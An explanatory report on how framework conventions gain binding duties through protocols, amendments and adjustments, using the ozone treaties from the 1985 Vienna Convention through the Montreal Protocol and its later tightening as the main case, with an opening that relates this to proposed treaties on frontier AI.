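# Framework conventions and protocols: when thin treaties lead to binding obligations, and what this means for frontier AI

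## What a framework convention binds states to, and what a protocol adds

A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on aims, accept general duties and set up a standing forum, while leaving specific duties to later agreements, usually called protocols. Governments have used the form mostly for environmental problems such as ozone loss and climate change, but also for tobacco and certain conventional weapons. AI is the newest candidate. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and in September 2026 Singapore called on states to explore one at the United Nations.

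A thin treaty of this kind would change little by itself for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built on them). Its value would lie mostly in any specific duties states agreed to later. On ozone, states went from a convention without limits to a protocol with binding cuts in under three years. On other problems, they agreed to specific duties much later, or only in part.

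### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, because no world legislature can impose one on a government. The general rules on how states agree to treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is separate from the 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer.

Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording but commits nobody. Governments then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, a signature expresses willingness to continue the process and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, but it does not yet bind the state to the treaty. The state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, a formal act that follows signature. A state that did not sign in time can accede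 instead, with the same legal effect.

Even then the treaty may not yet be in force. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* opened for signature in March 1985 and entered into force in September 1988, ninety days after its twentieth ratification. The states that had ratified it then became its parties, a term that also covers bodies such as the EU when they join a treaty in their own right.

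A party to the ozone convention can also leave by giving written notice once it has been a party for four years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. Leaving the convention means leaving its protocols too. The convention forbids reservations, which are exemptions from particular clauses that a state claims when it joins.

Protocols, too, bind only the states that consent to them. Only a party to the ozone convention may join one of its protocols, but no party has to. A government can therefore speak and vote at a convention's meetings for decades without accepting any specific limit.

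### Aims, duties and bodies

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes a framework convention as normally having clauses that set objectives, place broad commitments on the parties, and create bodies to keep the process going. The ozone convention has all three. Its preamble gives the aim, which is "to protect human health and the environment against adverse effects" from changes to the ozone layer. Its central duty is that the parties "shall take appropriate measures" to that end. It creates its main body in one sentence: "A Conference of the Parties is hereby established."

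A conference of the parties (COP) is the regular meeting at which a treaty's parties review it and make decisions under it. The ozone convention gives its COP a secretariat, a mandate to review the science, and the power to adopt protocols. The parties must cooperate toward adopting protocols, but the convention sets no deadline and doesn't list the subjects they should cover.

Framework conventions are legally binding. Taylor and Bettcher (2000), in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, described the approach as both binding and incremental when the World Health Organization was preparing its tobacco treaty, and Villalobos and Maas call the broad commitments "binding in their vague form". But a vague duty requires little. An annex to the ozone convention lists several chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are industrial chemicals, among the substances thought capable of altering the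 ozone layer. The parties undertake to study these substances and exchange information on their production and use, but no clause caps production. A party that refused to report on its measures at all would plainly be in breach, but one whose factories doubled their CFC output would have a respectable defence. It owes only "appropriate" measures, within its means and capabilities, and has to control harmful activities only "should it be found" that they do or probably will do damage. Another party might also be unable to take it to court. An unresolved dispute goes to a conciliation commission, which can only make recommendations, unless both parties have accepted arbitration or the International Court of Justice in advance or agree on some other course.

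Matz-Lück (2009) points out in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools* that framework conventions have no legal definition or fixed model, only a family resemblance. A treaty's title does not settle whether it is one, since the ozone convention, a standard example, does not have "framework" in its name.

### Ways of adding duties later

Protocols are the best-known way to add duties, but parties have several others, which differ in whom they bind and whether each government must ratify again. The table follows the rules of the ozone treaties and political scientist Thomas Gehring's wider survey of environmental law, *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (2007).

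| Route | What it does | Whom it binds | New ratification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Adds a separate treaty under the convention | Convention parties that ratify it | Yes |
| Amendment | Changes the text of a convention or protocol | Normally only the parties that ratify it | Yes |
| Annex, or a change to one | Sets out lists and technical detail | Every party that does not object in time | No |
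| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Tightens limits on substances already covered | Every party to the protocol, even one that voted against | No |
| COP decision | Interprets existing duties or fills gaps in them | In practice all parties; its legal force is often in dispute | No |
| Guideline | Advises on how to carry out an existing duty | Nobody, as a matter of law | No |

Amending a framework convention can be slow. Parties to the ozone convention must first seek consensus, meaning that no party formally objects. If they can't reach it, three quarters of those voting can adopt the amendment. It takes effect only after three quarters of all parties ratify it, and it binds only those that have accepted it. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) covers 691 multilateral environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015 and finds amendment rules in 335 of them. Most of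 these rules are stricter than the ozone convention's, because they let any party veto a change. Treaties with amendment rules had been amended 1.42 times on average, against 0.10 for the rest. The rules may not explain this gap, since states that expect to revise a treaty have more reason to write rules for doing so. Amendment rules were also less common where one member was much richer than the others, which Bélanger and Morin take as a sign that dominant states would rather keep their bargaining power than submit to a procedure.

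Unlike a protocol, a new annex to the ozone convention binds every party that does not object within six months, so even an inattentive or indifferent government takes on the duty. States accept this partly because the convention confines annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. Some older treaties put far more in their annexes. CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered wildlife, lists protected species in its annexes, and decisions about elephants or whales are not mainly technical. Gehring suggests that experience with such annexes may be why states later moved important duties into protocols, which bind only the governments that accept them.

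The drawback of opting out is that it can leave parties to the same treaty with quite different obligations. States have repeatedly added substances to the 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants. When Bélanger and Morin counted, Australia had accepted none of twenty additions, India eight and China eleven.

Of the routes in the table, only adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 protocol to the ozone convention, can openly bind a dissenting party to a new limit. The parties must try for consensus, but if that fails they can adopt a tighter limit by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The limit takes effect for all parties six months later. Gehring knew of no other treaty system that had copied this procedure.

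The legal status of COP decisions is the least clear of all. In 1994 the COP of the Basel Convention, the treaty on cross-border shipments of hazardous waste, decided by consensus to ban exports from the OECD's mostly rich members to the rest of the world. Some parties then argued that a COP could not change their substantive duties by decision alone. The parties adopted the ban again in 1995 as an amendment, which had still not entered into force in August 2006. Gehring nonetheless thinks that governments generally honour firmly worded decisions, whatever their legal status. A state that breaks one loses its reputation for reliability and may undo an agreement that benefits it. Many parties prefer to leave the legal question open, because settling it could deprive them of a quick way to make rules.

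### Thin, detailed or mixed

An alternative to a framework convention is a single treaty that settles a narrower matter in full. Matz-Lück calls such treaties "piecemeal". The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty comes close to this type. The treaty itself, rather than a later protocol, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that let others check that they are not building any.

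A hybrid between the two is specific where states already agree and general where they do not. Villalobos and Maas favour this form for AI and take their example from Matz-Lück. The 1989 Basel Convention set detailed rules on moving hazardous waste but left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol, which states concluded in 1999. The 1976 Barcelona Convention on the Mediterranean achieved a similar result by requiring states to accept a substantive protocol when they joined.

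States must still agree on the specific part of a hybrid, and the choice of treaty form does not produce that agreement. Protocols are subject to the same rules of consent as other treaties, and Matz-Lück concludes that the framework approach is "not per se easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements".

### For and against starting thin

The best argument for starting with a thin treaty is that governments seldom accept burdensome limits until they trust the evidence on how serious a problem is and what can be done about it. Gehring describes how joint scientific assessment within a treaty can change governments' positions. A government finds it harder to plead uncertainty once a method it has accepted shows its pollution drifting over the border. A fast-moving technology also raises the Collingridge dilemma, in which control is easiest early on, when people understand the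 consequences least. Villalobos and Maas add that a detailed treaty written in haste could lock in the law for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

Vague duties are also easy to accept, so more states join, including rivals who could not have agreed on anything specific. Members then have a forum that continues after the first negotiation. The 1940 convention on wildlife in the Americas and the 1968 African convention on nature created no bodies of their own to provide such a forum, and they became known as "sleeping treaties". The 1979 convention on long-range air pollution in Europe and North America began without meaningful commitments to cut the main pollutants, because its members could not agree on any, but it had eight protocols by the time Gehring wrote. He credits the standing process with keeping reluctant governments under pressure, though political scientists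 dispute how often a thin start leads to stronger commitments.

However, protocols can take years to follow. Villalobos and Maas compare the dates on which conventions and their follow-up agreements entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol came eleven years after the climate convention, and two protocols to the convention on biological diversity came ten and twenty-one years after it. The Montreal Protocol followed the ozone convention by only four months, but that figure understates the delay, because the convention itself had taken three and a half years to enter into force. Some of the climate delay came from ratification, since states had adopted the Kyoto text in 1997. Still, a decade is a long time to wait for the first specific duty. Meanwhile, governments may treat the general duties as all that is required of them, and some will ratify the convention but join none of its protocols.

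Matz-Lück argues that settling for a framework is already a sign of stalemate, and that the disagreements that kept limits out of the convention will remain when protocol talks begin. History supports at least her first point, since negotiators of both the 1985 ozone convention and the 1992 climate convention tried and failed to agree on hard limits. But this also weakens the case against frameworks based on delay. If deadlock produces both the thin convention and the slow protocol, the slowness doesn't prove that the thin convention did the harm. The fair comparison is with the detailed treaty the same states could have concluded at the time, and there may have been none. Lawrence Susskind, in a 1994 book on environmental diplomacy, called the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", but Gehring objects that Susskind blames it for difficulties that treaty systems have in general.

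### What would count as success

Hardening here means adding specific, legally binding duties to a regime that began with general ones. It is the most visible kind of progress and the easiest to overrate, because a treaty can harden while the states that cause most of the problem stay outside it. Participation therefore needs its own measure, based on the parties' share of the problem rather than their number. Only 25 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol immediately, but they included most of the major polluters. A protocol with a hundred parties and none of the main producers would be much less useful.

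Depth is how much a treaty changes what states do, compared with what they would have done without it. It is the hardest of these properties to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A precise, binding and universal treaty can still lack depth. Suppose a protocol obliges every party to cut an emission by five per cent, and every state ratifies and complies. If old factories were going to close anyway and reduce emissions by ten per cent, the protocol has not changed what states do.

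## Ozone, 1985 to 1987: from a convention without limits to a binding cut in CFCs

In September 1987, thirty months after the Vienna Convention, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which obliged its parties to halve their use of CFCs. Governments had been discussing CFC limits since 1983, and much of what ended their deadlock had little to do with the convention, although advocates of framework conventions often cite how quickly the protocol followed it.

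### The deadlock before Vienna

CFCs were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and used to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) took up the problem in 1977. In 1980 its Governing Council urged governments to cut their use of the two main CFCs and to stop adding production capacity, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985). In 1981 the Council set up a working group to draft a convention.

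The group first met in January 1982, and within two years it was discussing limits as well. Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted a draft annex on CFC controls. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC sprays, according to the essay *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). By October 1984 Canada, Norway, Sweden and the United States had submitted a revised protocol text, UNEP's *Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1984). The countries seeking controls became known as the Toronto Group. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, opposed them and proposed its own plan.

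The Toronto Group's plan let each state choose among four options. Three cut CFCs in sprays by 70 per cent, by 80 per cent, or entirely except for essential uses. The fourth cut total CFC use by 20 per cent. The Community proposed a 30 per cent cut in sprays and a cap on production capacity.

Each side had found a real flaw in the other's plan. The Commission of the European Communities' *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), written less than three weeks before the Vienna conference, pointed out that the growth in CFC use no longer came from sprays. Between 1976 and 1983, the main Western producers' sales for sprays had fallen from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes a year, while their sales for other uses had risen from 318,000 to 433,000. If the other uses grew at only 3 per cent a year, output would triple before 2030 even with sprays held at their 1983 level, and a ban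 on sprays would delay that increase by only a few years.

The American objection to a cap on capacity was equally sound. European plants were running at about 65 per cent of capacity, so output could grow by about half before the cap limited it. The American expert told the working group that irreparable damage might occur before then.

Both plans also would have required little new action from the countries behind them. Several Toronto Group members had already restricted CFC sprays, and the Community had already capped its production capacity and cut its own spray use. The American expert listed rewarding governments for what they had already done as an advantage of his side's plan. In January 1985 the working group stopped trying to choose between them and sent both texts to Vienna as alternatives.

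### A resolution instead of a limit

The Vienna conference adopted the convention with neither text attached. In a resolution printed in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), it also asked UNEP to reconvene a working group on a CFC protocol, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of controls, and authorised a later conference to adopt a protocol "if possible in 1987". It urged states to control their CFC emissions in the meantime.

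None of this was binding, because a conference resolution is not part of the treaty. Japan declared that a decision on whether to continue work on a protocol should wait for further scientific results.

The United States hosted a session of the workshop at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986, and formal negotiations began that December.

### What moved governments and producers

In May 1985, two months after Vienna, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. Few people had expected such a loss. That January, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had told the working group that historical data did not yet show a significant loss of total ozone attributable to human activity.

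IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* calls the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole a catalyst for the international response. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated the protocol's articles on controls and trade, described it in an oral history as one of the big events affecting the talks. The interview was published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. It is hard to say how much the discovery counted. Scientists had not yet established the cause of the hole when states adopted the protocol, and the preamble justifies the limits as "precautionary measures" without mentioning Antarctica. The hole probably mattered most because it made a distant risk seem near, which weakened the argument for waiting.

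American law was another source of pressure. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to propose rules for any substance it judged likely to endanger the public by damaging the ozone layer. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make the agency act on CFCs. According to a timeline in the University of Oregon's *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, Congress threatened unilateral cuts and trade bans. American negotiators had substantial support in Congress, where Senators Al Gore and Tim Wirth were among those urging action (Foreign Service Journal, 2010). Foreign producers could therefore no longer assume that blocking a treaty would preserve their access to the American market.

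American producers changed their position too. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, endorsed international limits in September 1986, after the industry had resisted further rules for years. Reinstein recalled that DuPont and several other companies were working on substitutes, while the British producer ICI had none yet. He thought the Community was looking out for ICI, and that the talks had become a sort of trade negotiation between companies that were ready for the new market and others that weren't.

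The substitutes cost more than CFCs and worked slightly less well, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were freely available. A treaty limiting CFCs would give customers a reason to switch. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that the companies making CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, and that the treaty opened new markets for them as it closed the old ones. If DuPont expected American regulation anyway, it had another reason to want a treaty, because a treaty would put its foreign rivals under the same limits.

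In 1987 CFC substitutes were still in development for many uses, so governments did more than ratify a solution that industry already had. The prospect of substitutes made limits acceptable, and the limits then made it worth paying for further development. Reinstein believed that the protocol itself gave companies the signal to get the substitutes ready.

### What the limit should measure

By 1987 the two sides also disagreed about what to limit. The Community wanted to limit production, while the United States and most other countries wanted to limit consumption, which they defined as production plus imports minus exports.

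A good deal of money depended on whether the treaty limited production alone or consumption as well. The Community exported about 40 per cent of its output, according to Reinstein. Suppose a producer makes 100 units, sells 60 at home and exports 40. If a treaty halves production alone, the producer can sell all 50 remaining units at home, leaving none for export. If the treaty also halves consumption, home use cannot exceed 30 units, which leaves 20 to export.

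By Reinstein's account, he and an old friend at the European Commission agreed over dinner that the only way out was to limit both. Both had instructions to hold out, so they persuaded a Swedish delegate to propose the compromise, and each promised to take it home as if it were a new idea. The Community accepted it fairly easily. The EPA wanted a harder line, and Reinstein pushed the compromise through over its objections during the final session in Montreal.

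The size and timing of the cuts also remained undecided until late in the negotiations. UNEP's draft for the Montreal conference still gave two possible deadlines for the 50 per cent cut, eight or ten years after the protocol entered into force.

### The 1987 terms

The conference adopted the text on 16 September 1987. The table gives its main rules as they stood then, taken from UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987).

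| Subject | Rule in the 1987 text |
|---|---|
| Five CFCs | Production and consumption at or below the 1986 level from mid-1989, 80 per cent of it from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998 |
| Three halons (bromine chemicals used in fire extinguishers) | Production and consumption at or below the 1986 level from 1992 |
| Developing countries using less than 0.3 kg a head | Ten extra years to meet each limit, as long as they stay within 0.3 kg a head |
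| Trade with non-parties | No imports of the chemicals from 1990, with restrictions on some products to follow |
| Entry into force | 1 January 1989, if at least eleven ratifications cover two thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption |

A note to the treaty text on Qanoon.om (1998), an Omani legal site, confirms that the protocol met the threshold and entered into force on that date.

Each limit applies to a party's total for a group of chemicals, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to the ozone layer. CFC-11 has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so cutting five tonnes of CFC-113 counts as much as cutting four tonnes of CFC-11. A government could therefore start with whichever uses were cheapest to replace. The three halons form a separate group, so no party could offset growth in halons by cutting CFCs.

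Other clauses accommodated particular states. Community members could meet their consumption limits jointly. A country already building CFC plants that its national legislation provided for could, under certain conditions, add their output to its 1986 baseline. This suited the Soviet Union, where the state planned such investments years ahead. Producers could exceed their production limits by 10 per cent of the 1986 level, and by 15 per cent at the last stage, to supply developing countries or to take over output from plants that closed elsewhere.

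The last cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, accounting for two thirds of all parties' consumption, blocked it. Tightening the limits by adjustment was easier because the two-thirds majority had to account for only half of total consumption. The parties later changed this rule for adjustments. The protocol also required expert assessments of the control measures from 1990 onwards, and the parties used these to tighten the limits considerably.

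The Montreal Protocol left the parties to decide at their first meeting how to deal with violations. It promised to help developing countries with substitutes but created no fund to pay for them. The parties added one in 1990.

The 1987 protocol required a deep cut in CFC use. Consumption in 1998 had to be 50 per cent below the 1986 level, whereas growth of 3 per cent a year, the rate the Commission used in its projections, would have put it about 43 per cent above. Some of that difference might have come about without the protocol, since the United States was considering its own limits, but it is too large to come just from old factories closing on schedule.

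### Why trade restrictions change the decision to join

A state that phases out CFCs protects the ozone layer for everyone, including states that do nothing, so each government has an incentive to let others bear the cost. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties removed much of that incentive.

Suppose that ten identical states can each phase out a chemical at a cost of 3, and that each phase-out gives every state a benefit of 1. A state that joins the treaty gains 1 from its own phase-out and pays 3, so joining changes its payoff by 1 − 3 = −2, however many others have joined. No state joins, so each gets 0. If all ten joined, each would get 10 − 3 = 7.

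Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.5 for every member. If *k* other states have joined, a state gets *k* − 0.5*k* by staying out and *k* + 1 − 3 by joining. The gain from joining is therefore 0.5*k* − 2.

| Other states already in (*k*) | Payoff outside | Payoff inside | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
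| 5 | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 7 | +2.5 |

A state is indifferent between joining and staying out when four others have joined, and does better by joining when at least five have. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which no state joins and one in which every state does. A state would lose 2 by joining alone in the first case and 2.5 by leaving alone in the second. So the restrictions can keep states in a full treaty, but they don't give any state a reason to join first.

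An entry threshold removes the risk of ratifying early. If a treaty takes effect only when six states have ratified it, an early ratifier owes no cuts until five others owe them too. Once six have ratified, every remaining state does better by joining. Montreal's threshold counted consumption as well as countries. This made sense because losing access to eleven tiny markets would not have worried any producer.

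Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, present a general model of this kind and interpret the Montreal threshold in the same way. They also had groups play the game in a laboratory. In one version, a single player could impose the link between trade and the public good on everyone. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to reach the tipping point. Groups tried the link less often under the second rule, but it succeeded more often when they did, and they ended up better off overall.

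The example assumes that the ten states are identical and that each knows what the others have done. It also assumes that members lose nothing by refusing to trade and that outsiders do not retaliate. Most importantly, it assumes that members are willing to apply the restrictions when the time comes.

Retaliation makes joining less attractive. If each outsider also imposes a loss of 0.5 on every member, the gain from joining becomes *k* − 6.5, so a state gains by joining only if at least seven others are in. The restrictions can also fail if a phase-out costs more. At a cost of 7 instead of 3, and without retaliation, the gain from joining is −6 + 0.5*k*, which is negative even when all nine others are in. Every state would still be better off with a full treaty than with none, at 10 − 7 = 3 each, but this trade penalty would be too small to keep states from leaving.

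### Would the members have carried out the threat?

Governments are often reluctant to impose trade sanctions because sanctions hurt the country that imposes them. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If CFC production simply moved to countries outside the treaty, members would have paid for cuts that did little for the ozone layer. Blocking trade would limit that shift.

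Members also had industries to protect. Reinstein gave the example of small refrigerators. A manufacturer outside the treaty could keep using cheap CFCs for coolant and insulating foam, and undersell American refrigerators in the American market. He said negotiators were thinking especially of South Korea, and wanted it to see that it would not profit from staying out. He also remembered South Korea as absent from Montreal, but the conference's official list of participants includes it.

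The text followed his three-stage proposal. Parties would first ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties, then list products containing them, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. Finally, they would study whether they could restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics washed in them. Experts later found such restrictions impracticable, and parties never adopted them, as Barrett also explains in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009).

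The protocol also restricted exports to non-parties. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract these exports when calculating its consumption, so every tonne would count against its own limit. From the same year, developing countries that had joined the protocol could not export the chemicals to non-parties at all.

The restrictions also had to comply with the world trade rules of the time, which barred countries from discriminating between states in the same position. Negotiators therefore exempted any non-party that reported its data and that the parties found to be meeting the protocol's limits. Reinstein recalled that only Colombia ever benefited. The exemption makes the threat easier to defend, because a state could avoid the ban by cutting its CFCs, even if it never joined the protocol.

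Barrett and Reinstein both say that parties never had to impose the trade restrictions. This could be because the threat worked or because no threat was needed. A 2015 study by the economist Ulrich Wagner, which Barrett and Dannenberg cite, provides better evidence. Wagner found that, because of the trade restrictions, ratification by some countries caused others to ratify.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* offers a rival explanation that gives the restrictions a smaller role and stresses that ozone loss was an unusually easy problem. Voters understood skin cancer, scientists agreed on causes and solutions, and reasonable substitutes for CFCs existed. Most countries expected the benefits of cutting CFCs to exceed the costs, and some influential ones would have had a net benefit even if they had acted alone.

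These two explanations are compatible. In the ten-state example, suppose that five states care enough about skin cancer to phase out the chemical whatever the others do, so they join without any threat. The other five would not gain by acting alone, but once they face five members and a trade ban, each gains by joining. Favourable costs can explain why the largest users went first, and trade restrictions can explain why others did not stay out of the agreement to take over their markets.

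### Did the convention cause the protocol?

There is a case against giving the Vienna Convention much credit for the later cut in CFCs. Governments were already negotiating over CFCs before they signed it, and at Vienna they had two rival texts and agreed on neither. The Toronto Group and the Community were about as far apart after the signing as before. The ozone hole, the pressure from Congress and DuPont's change of position did not result from the convention.

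The convention was not yet in force when states adopted the protocol, so its conference of the parties had never met. UNEP ran the talks just as it had before Vienna. The Montreal conference's final act cites a May 1985 decision of UNEP's Governing Council as the authority for calling the meeting. The resolution that set 1987 as the target date for the protocol was also separate from the convention, and states could have passed it without adopting a treaty.

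The convention was in one respect an extra hurdle, because the protocol could not enter into force until enough states had ratified the convention. In Montreal, Denmark promised on behalf of the Community that its members would ratify the convention as soon as possible, so that the protocol could start on time.

There is also a serious case that the Vienna package was more than an empty gesture. In EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985), the European Commission, whose side had resisted the Toronto Group's limits, described the Vienna resolution as having "launched the work" on a CFC protocol. At the Leesburg workshop, Richard Benedick, who became the chief American negotiator, called the Vienna agreement a landmark, according to UNEP (1986). He was welcoming delegates he hoped to win over, so his praise is weaker evidence, but the Vienna resolution had called for the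 workshop itself.

The convention had also settled many legal questions. The protocol uses the convention's secretariat, its procedure for new annexes and its rules on withdrawal. In January 1985 the working group was on its sixth reading of the draft convention and still had reservations about how to settle disputes and how the Community could join in its own name. In Vienna sixteen governments formally regretted the lack of compulsory dispute settlement but let the convention go ahead without it. If those arguments had still been open in September 1987, they would have taken time away from negotiating the percentage cuts and the trade rules at the three-day conference.

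The second case shows that the convention helped bring about the protocol, but not that it caused it. If states had left Vienna with only a resolution, the new science and the American pressure would still have come, and UNEP could still have called a conference. But governments would have had to write the legal framework and the limits at the same time. The working group had taken three years to write the framework alone, so an agreement in 1987 would have been less likely, though a later agreement would have been no less likely.

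## Ozone after 1987: how the limits were tightened

The 1987 limits would have halved CFC use, which was not enough to save the ozone layer. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades or longer, so chlorine levels would have kept rising even if every country had met the limits. Over the next two decades, governments agreed to end almost all CFC production worldwide by 2010 and brought dozens of other chemicals under the protocol. They did this through the regular expert reports and yearly meetings that the 1987 text had set up.

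### From an expert report to a new limit

Three standing panels advise the parties. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another assesses how ozone loss affects health and ecosystems. The third covers technology and economics. It includes engineers from the affected industries and reports which uses have workable substitutes and what switching would cost.

The panels must produce full assessments at least every four years. Second drafts of the 2026 scientific assessment are due by the end of January, according to a timetable from NOAA, the American oceanic and atmospheric agency. Outside reviewers comment in April, and the panel meets in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary. The summary is due in September, before the parties' annual meeting in November, and the full report is due at the end of December.

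A proposal to tighten a limit has to reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties can tighten the limit through an adjustment if the protocol already covers the chemical, but they need an amendment to add a new chemical.

Article 2(9) of the consolidated *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties decide the "scope, amount and timing" of further cuts and change the weights that reflect how much damage each chemical does. They must "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus" on these adjustments and may vote only "as a last resort".

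An adjustment takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the UN official who keeps its records, notifies the parties, unless they choose another date. The parties adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The adjustments adopted in September 1997 took effect on 4 June 1998.

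The 1987 voting rule included a consumption test, which gave a few large users great weight. The London amendment (text published by the Ozone Secretariat) replaced that test with the current requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. About 150 of today's 198 parties are developing countries. If every party voted, a proposal would need two-thirds of the votes, or 132, but about 25 industrialised countries could block it even if every developing country supported it.

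The parties have never used the vote. They adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, each time by consensus. The rule may still have helped, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to bargain than one with a veto. But it is hard to tell how much this mattered, because most governments may have wanted the cuts anyway. The majority also had reason to be careful about forcing a vote, since a party that lost could leave the protocol with a year's notice.

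### The main steps

The table shows the largest changes. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000) covers those made up to 1999. Phase-out dates apply to industrialised countries unless the table names another group.

| Meeting | Changed by adjustment | Changed by amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London 1990 | The five CFCs and three halons of 1987: full phase-out by 2000 | Ten more CFCs and two solvents added; Multilateral Fund created |
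| Copenhagen 1992 | CFC phase-out brought forward to 1996, halons to 1994 | HCFCs (weaker ozone-depleting substitutes for CFCs) and the pesticide methyl bromide added |
| Montreal 1997 | Methyl bromide: phase-out by 2005, or 2015 in developing countries | Licences required for imports and exports |
| Beijing 1999 | Lower ceilings on extra output meant for developing countries | HCFC production limited as well as consumption; one new chemical added |
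| Montreal 2007 | HCFC phase-out brought forward ten years, to 2020, or 2030 in developing countries, with small allowances for servicing | None |
| Kigali 2016 | None | HFCs (substitutes that do not damage ozone but warm the climate) added |

Some adjustments were much smaller. The original HCFC cap was a party's 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption. In 1995 the parties lowered the percentage from 3.1 to 2.8, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. A change that small would hardly have been worth asking every party to ratify.

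### CFC-11 from a 50 per cent cut to zero

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam, was one of the five CFCs limited by the 1987 protocol. Each revision lowered the limit for the group. The table shows the limit for an industrialised country as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
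| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The parties allowed exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries kept their ten-year delay and had to freeze CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

Governments could move this fast because the scientific evidence and the industry's position had changed. In March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. A year later the European Community, which had resisted the Toronto Group's plan before Vienna, backed a full phase-out.

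Some adjustments passed after the leading countries had already decided to act. The United States announced its own end-of-1995 deadline in February 1992, nine months before the Copenhagen meeting. The adjustment added little for such countries but mattered more for the others, which became bound to the same date without a new decision by their parliaments.

### Paying developing countries to join

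None of this would have worked for long without India and China. The 1987 text let a developing country use up to 0.3 kg of CFCs per person each year during its ten-year delay. With about two billion people between them, the two countries could have used 600,000 tonnes a year and still complied. That is more than the 530,000 tonnes of the two chief CFCs that the main Western producers sold in 1983.

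Both countries refused to join in 1987. They argued that industrialised countries had caused the damage and would now profit from selling the substitutes, while poorer countries would pay more for refrigerators that their people were only beginning to buy. The threat of trade restrictions was also weaker against them than against a small exporter, because each had its own CFC factories and a huge home market.

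In London, the parties met developing countries' main demand by creating the Multilateral Fund. They set a budget of $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined the protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The parties also acknowledged in the amended protocol that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on the money and technology they received. The United States had opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting, and the amendment states that the arrangement sets no precedent for other environmental problems.

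Industrialised countries pay into the Fund roughly in proportion to their UN dues. An executive committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised ones approves the spending. UN agencies, the World Bank or individual donor governments then carry out the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*.

The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the protocol. If a refrigerator factory must spend $2 million on new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the new process saves it $500,000 in running costs, the Fund would pay up to $1.5 million. It also pays for training, for the government offices that run licensing and reporting, and for closing chemical plants. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to shut down their CFC production in stages.

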